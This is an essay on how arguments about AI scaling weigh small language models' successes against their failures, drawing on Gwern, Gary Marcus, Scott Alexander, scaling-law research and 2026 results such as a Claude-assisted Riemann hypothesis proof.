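# Unequal treatment of small-model successes and failures in arguments about AI scaling

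## What small models are used to argue, and four ways to read them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers have made these models far more capable over the past several years, in good part by making them bigger, so people trying to predict AI's future argue about what still bigger models will do. Because nobody has built those models yet, they study existing ones and decide which results they expect to hold for bigger ones. People often use the same result to support opposite forecasts.

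In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, Gwern describes a model that completes a sentence about ice cream in a freezer with "melt" instead of "freeze". One explanation is that the model is too small. On this view, it has learned which words tend to appear near "ice cream", and it would get the physics right if it were larger and had trained on more text. Another explanation is that the design is wrong, because a system that only predicts words has no grasp of freezers at any size, and that a larger one will make the same kind of mistake somewhere less obvious. Gwern favours the first explanation but lists the second among the reasons for doubt, and one wrong word isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

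When a small model does something well, the first reader will usually expect a larger model to do it better, while the second may reply that the success was shallow and won't last. Each reader is then using one rule for successes and another for failures.

### Scale, loss and scaling laws

A model is small if it has far fewer parameters, or was trained with much less data or compute, than the system the argument is about. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets, and compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and the largest neural network anyone had trained at the time. But it is small in an argument about a system with a hundred times its compute. Scale covers parameters, training data and training compute together. Training runs the network on every piece of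 its training text, so compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times data.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is low when the token that actually comes next had a high probability. Because loss is an average over all the text, a glaring mistake may change it very little. Gwern imagines two models reading about a woman called Janelle, one that picks "he" or "she" at random and one that always picks "she". Any human reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

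A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to scale. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted separate curves for parameters, data and compute, each on the condition that the other ingredients were not holding the model back. All of them were power laws, meaning that each multiplication of scale by ten cuts the loss by the same proportion. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor:

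L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or parameters, or data), and A and α are positive constants fitted to the results. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, since part of any text is unpredictable. Only the loss above this floor shrinks as C grows.

The exponent α is small for language models, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. For GPT-3, Gwern uses a version of the curve without the floor, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is measured in days of computing at 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3 took about 3,640 such days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times the compute gives 1.55, about a tenth lower. A thousand times gives 1.24, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports steeper curves, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 across vision, language and audio. With an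 exponent of 0.35, a tenfold increase more than halves the loss.

These curves describe the effect of scale when the training method stays the same. Better methods can lower the loss too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 post that released the figures, attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and in compute, without separating their contributions. So "the newer model did better" and "the larger model did better" are separate claims, and people who compare model generations easily infer the second from the first.

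Finally, a result transfers when it holds in both a small model and a larger one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats transfer as external validity, the social scientists' term for whether a finding holds outside the experimental setting.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from small models

The reason is cost. Developers of the largest models, as König and colleagues put it, work at a size where they can train a model only once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), OpenAI would have needed a training run of 10^27 operations to keep GPT-5 on the trend of earlier GPT models, and that run would probably have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months. A run that size is too expensive to repeat just to test a different arrangement of layers.

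Experiments on small models take very little compute. When parameters and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run of a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Developers therefore compare designs, data mixtures and training settings on small models, then use the best ones in the full-size model.

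This often works. One team that König and colleagues cite predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But confirming that results from small models transfer requires training a larger one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes prediction from small models as ubiquitous in language model development but not always reliable, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found relatively few systematic studies of when the conclusions carry over. Anyone who argues about the next generation of models relies on some assumption about transfer, even if they don't state it.

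### Successes and failures

That assumption can differ for successes and failures. Gwern's essay is an example of one unequal reading, and a sceptical 2024 article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil is an example of the opposite. Two other groups treat both kinds of result alike.

| | Successes transfer | Successes do not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures transfer** | Developers who choose designs on small models | AI Snake Oil |
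| **Failures do not transfer** | Gwern | Researchers who distrust all small-scale results, as Lourie and colleagues describe them |

For Gwern, the important question about GPT-3 is "whether there is any way which it might work", and a list of its mistakes does not answer that. The essay attributes some of GPT-3's poor test scores to bad prompts and to the way its training text was cut into tokens. It suggests that GPT-2 failed to pick up new tasks from a few examples because it was too small. But it extends the falling loss curve upward by another factor of a thousand to consider what a future model might gain.

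AI Snake Oil accepted the same curves but drew much weaker conclusions from them. It argued that scaling laws only measure next-word prediction, which users hardly care about, and that no law governs the appearance of new abilities, so past gains did not guarantee future ones. It did, however, treat poor results on unfamiliar tasks as evidence about future models. If models can do little beyond what their training text contains, then more data stops helping once that text covers every task. The newsletter called the evidence incomplete and said only that it leaned towards this view, although it also saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence.

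The developers in the top left of the table drop a design that does badly in a small model and scale up one that does well. In the simplest version, described by König and colleagues, they assume that a change to the training recipe has the same effect at every size. In a more careful version, the effect can vary with size as long as it varies predictably. For example, the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually falls as models grow, and developers can fit a curve to that too.

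Others think small models teach us little either way. Lourie and colleagues say that many researchers now believe this, but they think the belief is mistaken and results from bad tuning. Before training, a researcher has to choose settings such as the learning rate, and small models are much more sensitive to the choice. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations they tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could see no scaling law with four combinations at each size, but an accurate one appeared with 256. A researcher who tries only a few combinations may well get a poor small model and blame its size. However, the paper's finding is about loss when the model changes and the data is held fixed, and Lourie and colleagues do not claim that small runs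 are a reliable guide to choosing data.

Neither of the unequal readings is a fallacy in itself. A star visible through a small telescope will also be visible through a larger one, but a star the small one misses may still appear in the larger one, so only the successes transfer. By contrast, a bridge's weight grows with the cube of its length and the strength of its beams only with the square, so a scale model that stands up proves little about the full-size bridge, while one that collapses under its own weight is strong evidence that the full-size bridge would too. In both cases, a known mechanism justifies the unequal treatment.

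Small models' successes would transfer to larger models better than their failures only if larger models keep what smaller ones learn and the failures come from a shortage of something that scale supplies. Failures would transfer better only if they come from something that stays the same as the model grows, such as its design or training objective, and the successes depend on something that runs out. Either account could be right about arithmetic, for example, and wrong about following instructions.

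### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

People also disagree about what scaling is supposed to achieve. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls predictably, as a power law, with training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities keep appearing as loss falls, without fundamentally new designs. (Abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack are called "emergent".) Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting by itself, and that the strong one can't be tested as it stands.

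The freezer question is about the strong hypothesis. Since the mistake barely affects the loss, a larger model could match its predicted loss exactly and still answer "melt". Forecasting abilities from a loss curve therefore requires a further premise about how loss and abilities are related.

OpenAI's figures are some evidence for such a premise. On its test set of code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company proposes loss as a shared benchmark for general intelligence partly on that basis, but grants that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, which alone would produce a correlation between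 loss and mathematical ability. I would give the figures no more weight than he does.

Gwern uses similar terms but means something different by the weak hypothesis. In Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis", which is close to the one above, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge if researchers find a design that scales and train ever larger versions of it. The "weak scaling hypothesis", which Gwern attributes to the AI laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must still discover the right algorithms for separate components, roughly like the parts of the brain, and that each component can then scale. Someone who holds this view about design could easily side with the reader who blamed the freezer mistake on a missing component, whereas Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak hypothesis is compatible with either reader's explanation.

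### What "too small" can mean

Someone who says a model failed because it was small may mean any of three causes. Gwern combines two of them in saying that GPT-2 was too small or shallow, "or perhaps not trained long enough on enough data".

The most literal meaning is that the model has too few parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls such a model capacity-limited and says that giving it more data "mostly repeats a lesson the model cannot fully represent".

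A model can also have many parameters but too little training text, or the wrong kind. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, but a DeepMind team found two years later that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues write that early language models, including GPT-3, were under-trained as a result. GPT-3 had many parameters but too little data, so it is not obvious that its failures should count as those of a large model. The kind of text matters too. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

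The third cause is poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompting, sampling or light further training. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what it can do without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Some of that work went well beyond light further training, so not all of it is elicitation in the strict sense. Still, a critic who had tested GPT-4 without these methods and blamed its failures on too little pretraining would often have been wrong.

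The freezer mistake could have any of these causes, and each suggests a different experiment. Researchers can add parameters and keep the training text the same, or keep the number of parameters the same and train on more and better text. The easiest check is to ask the same model again with a clearer prompt, or with room to reason in steps. If it then answers "freeze", the model was already large enough to answer correctly.

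## The case for blaming failures on size and projecting successes upward

Anyone who blames the freezer mistake on size has to explain what a larger model would have that the smaller one lacked. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written when GPT-3 was new, offers one explanation. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and still followed the scaling curve.

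### Shortcuts and general solutions

Gwern argues that a large network contains a vast number of "sub-models", each a different way of predicting the training data. Some memorise pieces of text, some rely on surface features, and a few carry out a general procedure. Training finds the memorising and surface-feature sub-models first because they are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent, which Gwern sums up as "neural nets are lazy". If the parameters, data or compute run out at that point, the network can have a low loss and still lack important parts of the real solution.

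Addition shows how more scale could change the outcome. Gwern estimates that a network can probably memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space an addition algorithm would need. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so memorizing a table of answers works just as well for small sums. But there are a million ways to add numbers below 1,000, and ten billion for numbers below 100,000. Once the training text contains enough of these longer sums, the table becomes too big to keep, and the network can predict the text using less space by learning the algorithm. Gwern thinks the switch from table to algorithm may be abrupt.

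If this is right, it makes sense to blame failures on size and to expect successes to continue in larger models. A model that fails on five-digit sums may still be using its table, in which case more data or parameters would help. Larger versions of a model that succeeds on two-digit sums should also succeed, even if they use a different method, since an algorithm for long sums also handles short ones. Even if a sceptic is right that the small model's arithmetic is shallow, a larger model's arithmetic may not be.

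Sometimes a model fails because its training data lacks variety. Gwern cites experiments with video games in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. A model may also have too few parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion to hold everything it learned, and Gwern suggests in *GPT-3 Creative Writing*, a long page of experiments with the model, that different subjects interfered with one another. The OpenAI researcher Jason Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, makes a similar guess, that small models have to ration what they memorise. These explanations are conjectures, and Gwern describes the underlying questions as heavily debated, saying only that the answer probably lies in "some mix" of several lines of research.

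### What a text predictor learns as its loss falls

Gwern also describes the order in which a text predictor learns things. The figures below, in bits per character, are rough illustrations based on watching small models that predict one character at a time. They aren't comparable to GPT-3's loss of 1.73, which is per token.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet; it treats every character as equally likely |
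| About 5 | How common each letter is and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genre; a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person doing the same task |

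Most of the fall in loss comes early and has little to do with reasoning. At 3 bits per character, the model still produces gibberish, though it spells the words correctly. Near the end, the remaining mistakes are ones like a character being alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, or an essay wandering from its argument. These mistakes are rare and, like a wrong pronoun, barely affect the loss. Suppose that confusion about who is dead adds five bits to the loss each time it matters, and that it matters once in 100,000 characters of text. Eliminating this confusion would lower the average loss by 0.00005 bits per character.

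This is why Gwern says that "the last bits are deepest". Gwern estimated that the best models of the time were still more than 0.4 bits short of people, and that this gap contained everything they got wrong about causes, motives and logic. Gwern compares this to the differences between people. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea, but one bad decision out of millions can put a person in prison. On this view, a model progressing toward human-level prediction will make reasoning errors until quite late, so those errors are poor evidence that it won't get there.

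Before GPT-3, Gwern had never been convinced by the argument that a perfect predictor of human text would have to understand the text. Gwern calls the argument "logically impeccable" but lists several reasons for doubt. Some algorithms would provably solve AI, but nobody can use them because they need a computer bigger than the universe. Reaching a low enough loss might take more text than exists. Loss might fall so slowly as models grow that they would have to be a hundred orders of magnitude larger. The design might be unable to handle abstraction, so that performance levels off. Or the model might keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts, without ever starting to reason.

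The last possibility is the hardest to rule out, because the loss curve would not reveal it. Saving a hundredth of a bit by learning obscure place names lowers the loss exactly as much as saving it by learning logic. Gwern answers all these doubts by pointing out that GPT-3 did acquire new abilities, so "apparently, it would've worked fine". This is good evidence about the abilities GPT-3 had, but weaker evidence about the ones it still lacked.

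Gwern also asks what another 30% fall in loss would bring, given how much GPT-3 gained from what Gwern describes as a halving of GPT-2's loss. The loss actually fell by about a quarter. Gwern compared a GPT-2 figure in bits (3.3) with a GPT-3 figure in nats (1.73), and a nat is about 1.44 bits. If anything, the correction helps Gwern's case, because it means the new abilities came from a smaller improvement. But Gwern answers the question with "I don't know", and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the abilities would appear where they did.

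### What a failed prompt can show

Some failures have nothing to do with what the model has learned. On 17 July 2020 Gwern reminded GPT-3 users on Twitter that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling means generating text by drawing each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail. Arram Sabeti likewise wrote in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) that a failure only proves that the prompt didn't work.

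For a single prompt, it is sound to treat a success as stronger evidence than a failure. A model that has an ability can fail to show it because the request was ambiguous, because random sampling picked a bad token, or because the problem needed more steps than the model can carry out before answering. GPT-3 also continues text rather than trying to be right, so if the prompt reads like a conversation with a slow pupil, a wrong answer may be the best prediction. A model without the ability will rarely get the right answer to an open-ended question by chance.

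Suppose, for illustration, that a model that can do a task succeeds on 30% of reasonable prompts, and a model that can't succeeds by luck on 2%. One success is then 15 times as probable from the capable model (a likelihood ratio of 15). One failure is only 1.4 times as probable from the incapable model, because both models usually fail. But ten failures, on prompts different enough to count as independent, are about 29 times as probable from the incapable model.

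So the maxim is too strong as a rule about any amount of testing, and Gwern's own practice is more careful. In one test, Gwern gave GPT-3 examples of a parity problem, which asks whether a count is odd or even, and looked directly at the probabilities of the two possible answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained, which is evidence that GPT-3 could not solve the problem, at least when asked that way. The other half of the maxim, that a success shows ability, also needs qualifying. Anyone who keeps rewording a yes-or-no question will soon get the right answer by luck, and when a prompt supplies the opening sentences of the desired text, the result is partly due to the prompt.

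The maxim is about elicitation, and the best evidence for it comes from models whose size did not change. On a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's tests, and Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%. Putting commas in long numbers improved its addition. A plain prompt with no examples produced better translations from French than OpenAI's prompt with ten. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of these models, and his colleague Ernest Davis had tested GPT-3 for failures through a text game built on it. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly.

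None of this is a reason to expect a larger model to do better, because the same model gave both the wrong answers and the right ones. Saying that a model was asked badly is a different argument from saying that a bigger one will manage. As a rule of thumb, Gwern blames most of GPT-3's errors on too little room for text, poor prompts, noisy sampling, and the way the text is cut into tokens. The number of parameters isn't on that list. A model with ten times the parameters and the same tokens would still have trouble with individual letters.

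Size does affect how easily an ability shows, though. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 poems by a version of GPT-2 specially trained on poetry to find one worth showing, but only about five by GPT-3 with a good prompt. By the maxim's standard, both models could write a good poem, though the larger one did so far more often, at least in Gwern's judgement.

### Brains and five-year-olds

Marcus argued that GPT-2's knowledge was still "superficial and unreliable" despite enormous amounts of data and compute, and he took this as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already noted that later versions fixed most of the flaws Marcus listed. In 2022, he replied to Marcus by comparing sizes. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Nobody knows how to count the brain's parameters, but Alexander's "irresponsible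 answer" is 100 trillion. By that estimate, GPT-2 could reason a little at 1/100,000 the size of a brain, and GPT-3 could reason noticeably better at 1/1,000 the size. Alexander could not see how this progression showed that no system of this kind would ever match a brain.

He concludes only that the failures are not strong evidence against a brain-sized model, and doesn't claim that one would definitely reason as well as a person. But his argument depends heavily on the 100 trillion figure. If human-level reasoning needed only ten billion parameters, GPT-3 would already have had more than enough, and its mistakes would be strong evidence against the design.

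The comparison also leaves out training data, of which the models had far more than any person. In a later essay, Gwern calls the scaling paradigm broadly correct but counts it as an unexplained anomaly that people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data than neural networks do. A critic could fairly say that if a system has read more than anyone could in a lifetime and still gets the freezer example wrong, its small size is not its only problem.

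Marcus also argued that GPT made ridiculous mistakes because it had no model of the world. Alexander asked a five-year-old the same questions Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right, against GPT-3's 63%. He points out that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain and uses the same processes as an adult, only less well. He also cites the psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one of them that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears were there, the peasant refused to say because he had seen only black ones. Alexander infers that people build logic out of simpler pattern-matching, with schooling and concentration, and thinks a large enough network might build it the same way.

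One child and one list of questions make a very small study, and two systems can get similar scores for different reasons. Everyone knows that five-year-olds grow into adults who can answer these questions, whereas Alexander and Marcus disagreed about GPT's future. But the example does show that silly mistakes alone don't prove that a component is missing. Alexander described himself as "close to 50-50" on whether world-modelling would emerge from scale without anyone building it in.

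Alexander also put a 97% chance on there being, by 2030, a language model based on deep learning that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. He put 66% on there being one by then that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old at such questions. His other three estimates were about whatever system people eventually agree to call artificial general intelligence. He gave a 90% chance that it would be an important descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3, 66% that it would also not need a paradigm shift towards the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus favours, and 40% that it would need no further paradigm shift at all. Alexander therefore thought it more likely than not that new ideas would be needed as well as scale, but he still thought Marcus was wrong to dismiss the approach because of small models' mistakes.

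### Ideas that do not work yet

The same reasoning applies to how model builders decide which ideas to abandon. Yi Tay, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* that researchers mostly test a new idea at a single size because testing at many sizes is expensive. They may therefore abandon an idea that didn't help a small model but would have given a large one new abilities.

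A researcher who compares two methods too early can pick the wrong one. One method may have a lot of human knowledge built in, such as hand-written rules of grammar. It does well with little compute and then levels off, because the rules restrict what it can learn. The other assumes less, does badly at first, and overtakes the first once it has enough compute. Since the price of computing has fallen roughly tenfold every five years for decades, a method that fails today may work later. General methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' own understanding, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the "bitter lesson" of AI's history.

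One of Gwern's examples is OpenAI's attempt to play the video game Dota 2. According to the company's Wojciech Zaremba, people said that existing methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had no chance. Some at OpenAI had wondered whether the approach was a dead end, but the methods worked extremely well once they had enough scale. Gwern also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years, which he blamed on weak hardware.

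These are examples of ideas that eventually worked. Ideas that failed in small models and again in large ones are much less memorable, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often retrying succeeds. Tay also warns that ideas which are excellent at small scale can "fail miserably" with more compute.

One of Tay's own results also complicates the claim that a model failed because it was small. He and his colleagues trained Google's PaLM models a little further on a different mix of prediction tasks, adding about 0.1% to the compute. On some hard tasks, the resulting models with 8 or 62 billion parameters could match the original with 540 billion. Before that experiment, it was reasonable to blame the smaller models' failures on their size, because the larger model succeeded. But the change in training fixed some of those failures without adding parameters, so whether a model is too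 small for a task depends on how it is trained.

"Not yet" also leaves open how long to wait. A third method that assumed even less might need more compute than anyone will have for decades, and a researcher with a job to do this year should use something else. The advice is more useful with an estimate of the scale at which the idea should start working. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, on the need for "conviction" that existing methods would succeed with enough data and compute. But even Sutskever later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025.

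### Whether ability can fall back

The strongest version of this position starts from the fact that a success shows this kind of training can produce an ability, while a failure shows only that one model, trained and prompted in one way, did not display it. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* also cites a proof that the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, is capable of general reasoning in principle when it can write out intermediate steps, though this doesn't mean that training on next-word prediction will produce it. The position also draws on a mechanism by which more data and parameters favour general solutions, and on a series of models that had already gained abilities nobody planned. Together, these points make it seem reasonable to give successes much more weight than failures.

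This case assumes that ability rises with scale and does not fall back. If so, a larger model can do whatever a smaller one can, but a smaller model's failure does not show whether a larger one would also fail.

However, the premise does not imply that the failures will go away. Alexander imagines a test of every reasoning problem one might ask a human, on which GPT-2 gets 20% and GPT-3 gets 40%, and asks why some later GPT shouldn't get 100%. It might, but a score that rose to 60% and stayed there would also fit the premise, because it would never fall. To predict that a particular failure will disappear, a proponent also has to show that only a lack of scale is holding the score down. The story about addition tries to show this for arithmetic by explaining why a table stops being worthwhile, but other tasks would need their own explanation.

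The premise also has to hold for the task in question. A lower loss does not guarantee better performance on every task, although Gwern writes that "everything gets better as it gets larger". Researchers have found tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. On those tasks, it would be wrong to project a small model's successes upward or to blame its failures on its size.

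## The case for treating failures as design faults and discounting successes

Inverse scaling helps the sceptics, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. Gary Marcus, the best known of them, accepts that larger models usually get more questions right. He denies that this brings them closer to understanding the world, and he thinks their mistakes are a better guide than their successes to how they work. On this view, the cause of the mistakes stays the same as a model grows. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that some sceptics blame the structure of language models and others blame their training. It also says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

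### Kinds of failure

Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of GPT-3's failures in 2020. When Alexander pointed out in June 2022 that a newer version got several of the same questions right, Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the particular questions mattered less than the general weaknesses behind them. He and Davis had sorted the failures into biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. A later model might answer any one question correctly and still be weak at that kind of reasoning.

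There are good reasons to count kinds of failure rather than individual questions. Random sampling can change GPT-3's answer from one run to the next. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so they had to use someone else's and could try only about 150 examples. Marcus calls the result a good hunch at best and doesn't expect every example to hold up. Developers can also fix the answer to one question by adding it to the training text, which may not improve the answers to other questions. And Alexander retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so, as Davis pointed out, he couldn't have noticed any that only the new version got wrong.

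Marcus also named his kinds of failure early. *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed* quotes his 2012 article, which said that deep learning lacked ways of representing causes and had no obvious way of making logical inferences. *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, went to press before either had heard of GPT-2. He uses this history to answer Alexander's complaint that critics find a trivial task the model fails, watch a bigger model do it, and then move on to a slightly less trivial one. Marcus says the kinds of failure have stayed the same as the tasks changed. In 2022, after the instruction to think "step by step" raised GPT-3's benchmark scores, Davis tried it once and got the answer that a dead cow would be alive again in nine months.

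However, "physical reasoning" covers endlessly many questions, and nobody gets all of them right. Marcus grants that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". A proponent can fairly ask how rare errors would have to be before he called the change qualitative. If one new error is always enough to show that the problem remains, no improvement can count against that claim. A sceptic can avoid this by naming an error rate in advance or by comparing the model with people on the same questions.

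In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus calls the failures evidence, not proof, that researchers should consider alternatives. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if a future "GPT-10" could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. But the promise applies only if GPT-10 is just like GPT-3 except bigger. Developers have since changed much more than size, so a system could now do all of this without meeting his condition.

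Failures of the same kind can also have different causes. In 2026 the research group Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian released a test of 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car will fit between parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. People got 93.1% right and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, according to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). An analysis of more than 8,500 wrong answers attributed 94% of them to the model missing something visible in the picture and only 5% to faulty logic, even though the questions seem to test physical and social reasoning. Scale Labs blames the design of the models' vision. That is a different fault from the one Marcus describes and would need a different repair.

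The mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguishes kinds of problem more carefully. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) tries out descriptions of what the models do well and rejects those that known results contradict. For example, someone who thinks the models are mainly good at finding counterexamples has to explain the difficult statements they have proved. Gowers offers no crisp classification and expects the picture to change quickly. Still, a single result can refute a description of this sort, so it is more informative when one survives.

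### Why a success might count for less

Marcus attributes the improvements to newer models' larger stores of data about how people use sequences of words. A model with more of this data can match more questions to something it has seen, without having any model of the world. As Alexander reconstructs the view in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, even a GPT that solved every reasoning problem would be doing something like consulting a giant lookup table. Alexander replies that people don't have a tidy model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If he is right, a large enough collection of patterns might differ from a world model only in degree.

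The sceptics' unequal treatment reverses Gwern's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Suppose a system with a sound model of the physical world gets 1% of simple questions about that world wrong, while a system that only matches patterns gets 20% wrong. A failure is then 20 times as probable from the pattern-matcher, but a success is only about 1.2 times as probable from the system with the sound model, because both usually succeed.

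The two arguments differ on how often a capable system fails by accident. Gwern thinks that bad prompts and unlucky sampling make this common, so a failure is weak evidence that the system lacks an ability. Marcus thinks that a system that understood cows would hardly ever say that a dead one will revive, so even one such answer is strong evidence that it doesn't understand them. Even on Marcus's assumption, a run of successes is evidence of a sound model. With the same illustrative figures, 20 correct answers in a row are about 71 times as probable from the system with the sound model as from the one without it.

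But if the questions were in the training text, both systems would get them all right, and we would learn nothing from the successes. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022, noting that OpenAI kept its training data secret, but he had no evidence that it had happened.

The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is unusually open about treating failures and successes differently. It describes models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.5 failing at tasks that many schoolchildren could do, and takes this as strong evidence that language models won't reach general intelligence without a breakthrough. But it says that if later models succeed at every one of these tasks, that will be "zero evidence" that language models can get there without one, because developers can read about the tasks and train models on them without making the models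 any better at unfamiliar problems. This is a good reason to ignore later success on the published tasks, but not success on new tasks of the same sort that the developers have never seen.

One of the essay's examples could also be a failure of elicitation. Claude lost track of the pieces in a sliding-tile puzzle and couldn't solve it. But when the tester first asked how one might solve such puzzles in general and then gave it the same puzzle, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. A proponent would say that Claude had the ability all along. According to the essay, a system that needs this kind of hint won't cope with problems nobody has anticipated.

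### Successes in mathematics

Marcus's explanation of successes has changed over time, most clearly in mathematics. *Math is hard* (Marcus 2023) discusses a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus writes that 70% accuracy would be great for free throws in basketball but is terrible for multiplication. Someone who has learned the procedure should get nearly every answer right, so the errors are a good reason to think that this model hadn't learned it. However, the article's subtitle extends the conclusion to any amount of training data, which a test of one small model can't show.

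By 2025 models were improving quickly at mathematics and coding. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) suggested that this was because developers can generate huge amounts of verified training data in those fields. In other fields he saw the same unreliability, even in Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. He also pointed to research by Apple, discussed in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), in which models that reason before answering still failed on classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi when the puzzles went beyond their training.

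Then in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had published one. With the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocks the idea that language models only repeat what they have read.

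Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing and doesn't attribute it to memorisation. He says it took months of guidance from Alpöge and relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean. He doubts that the success will carry over to medicine and business, which have nothing comparable, and he compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue.

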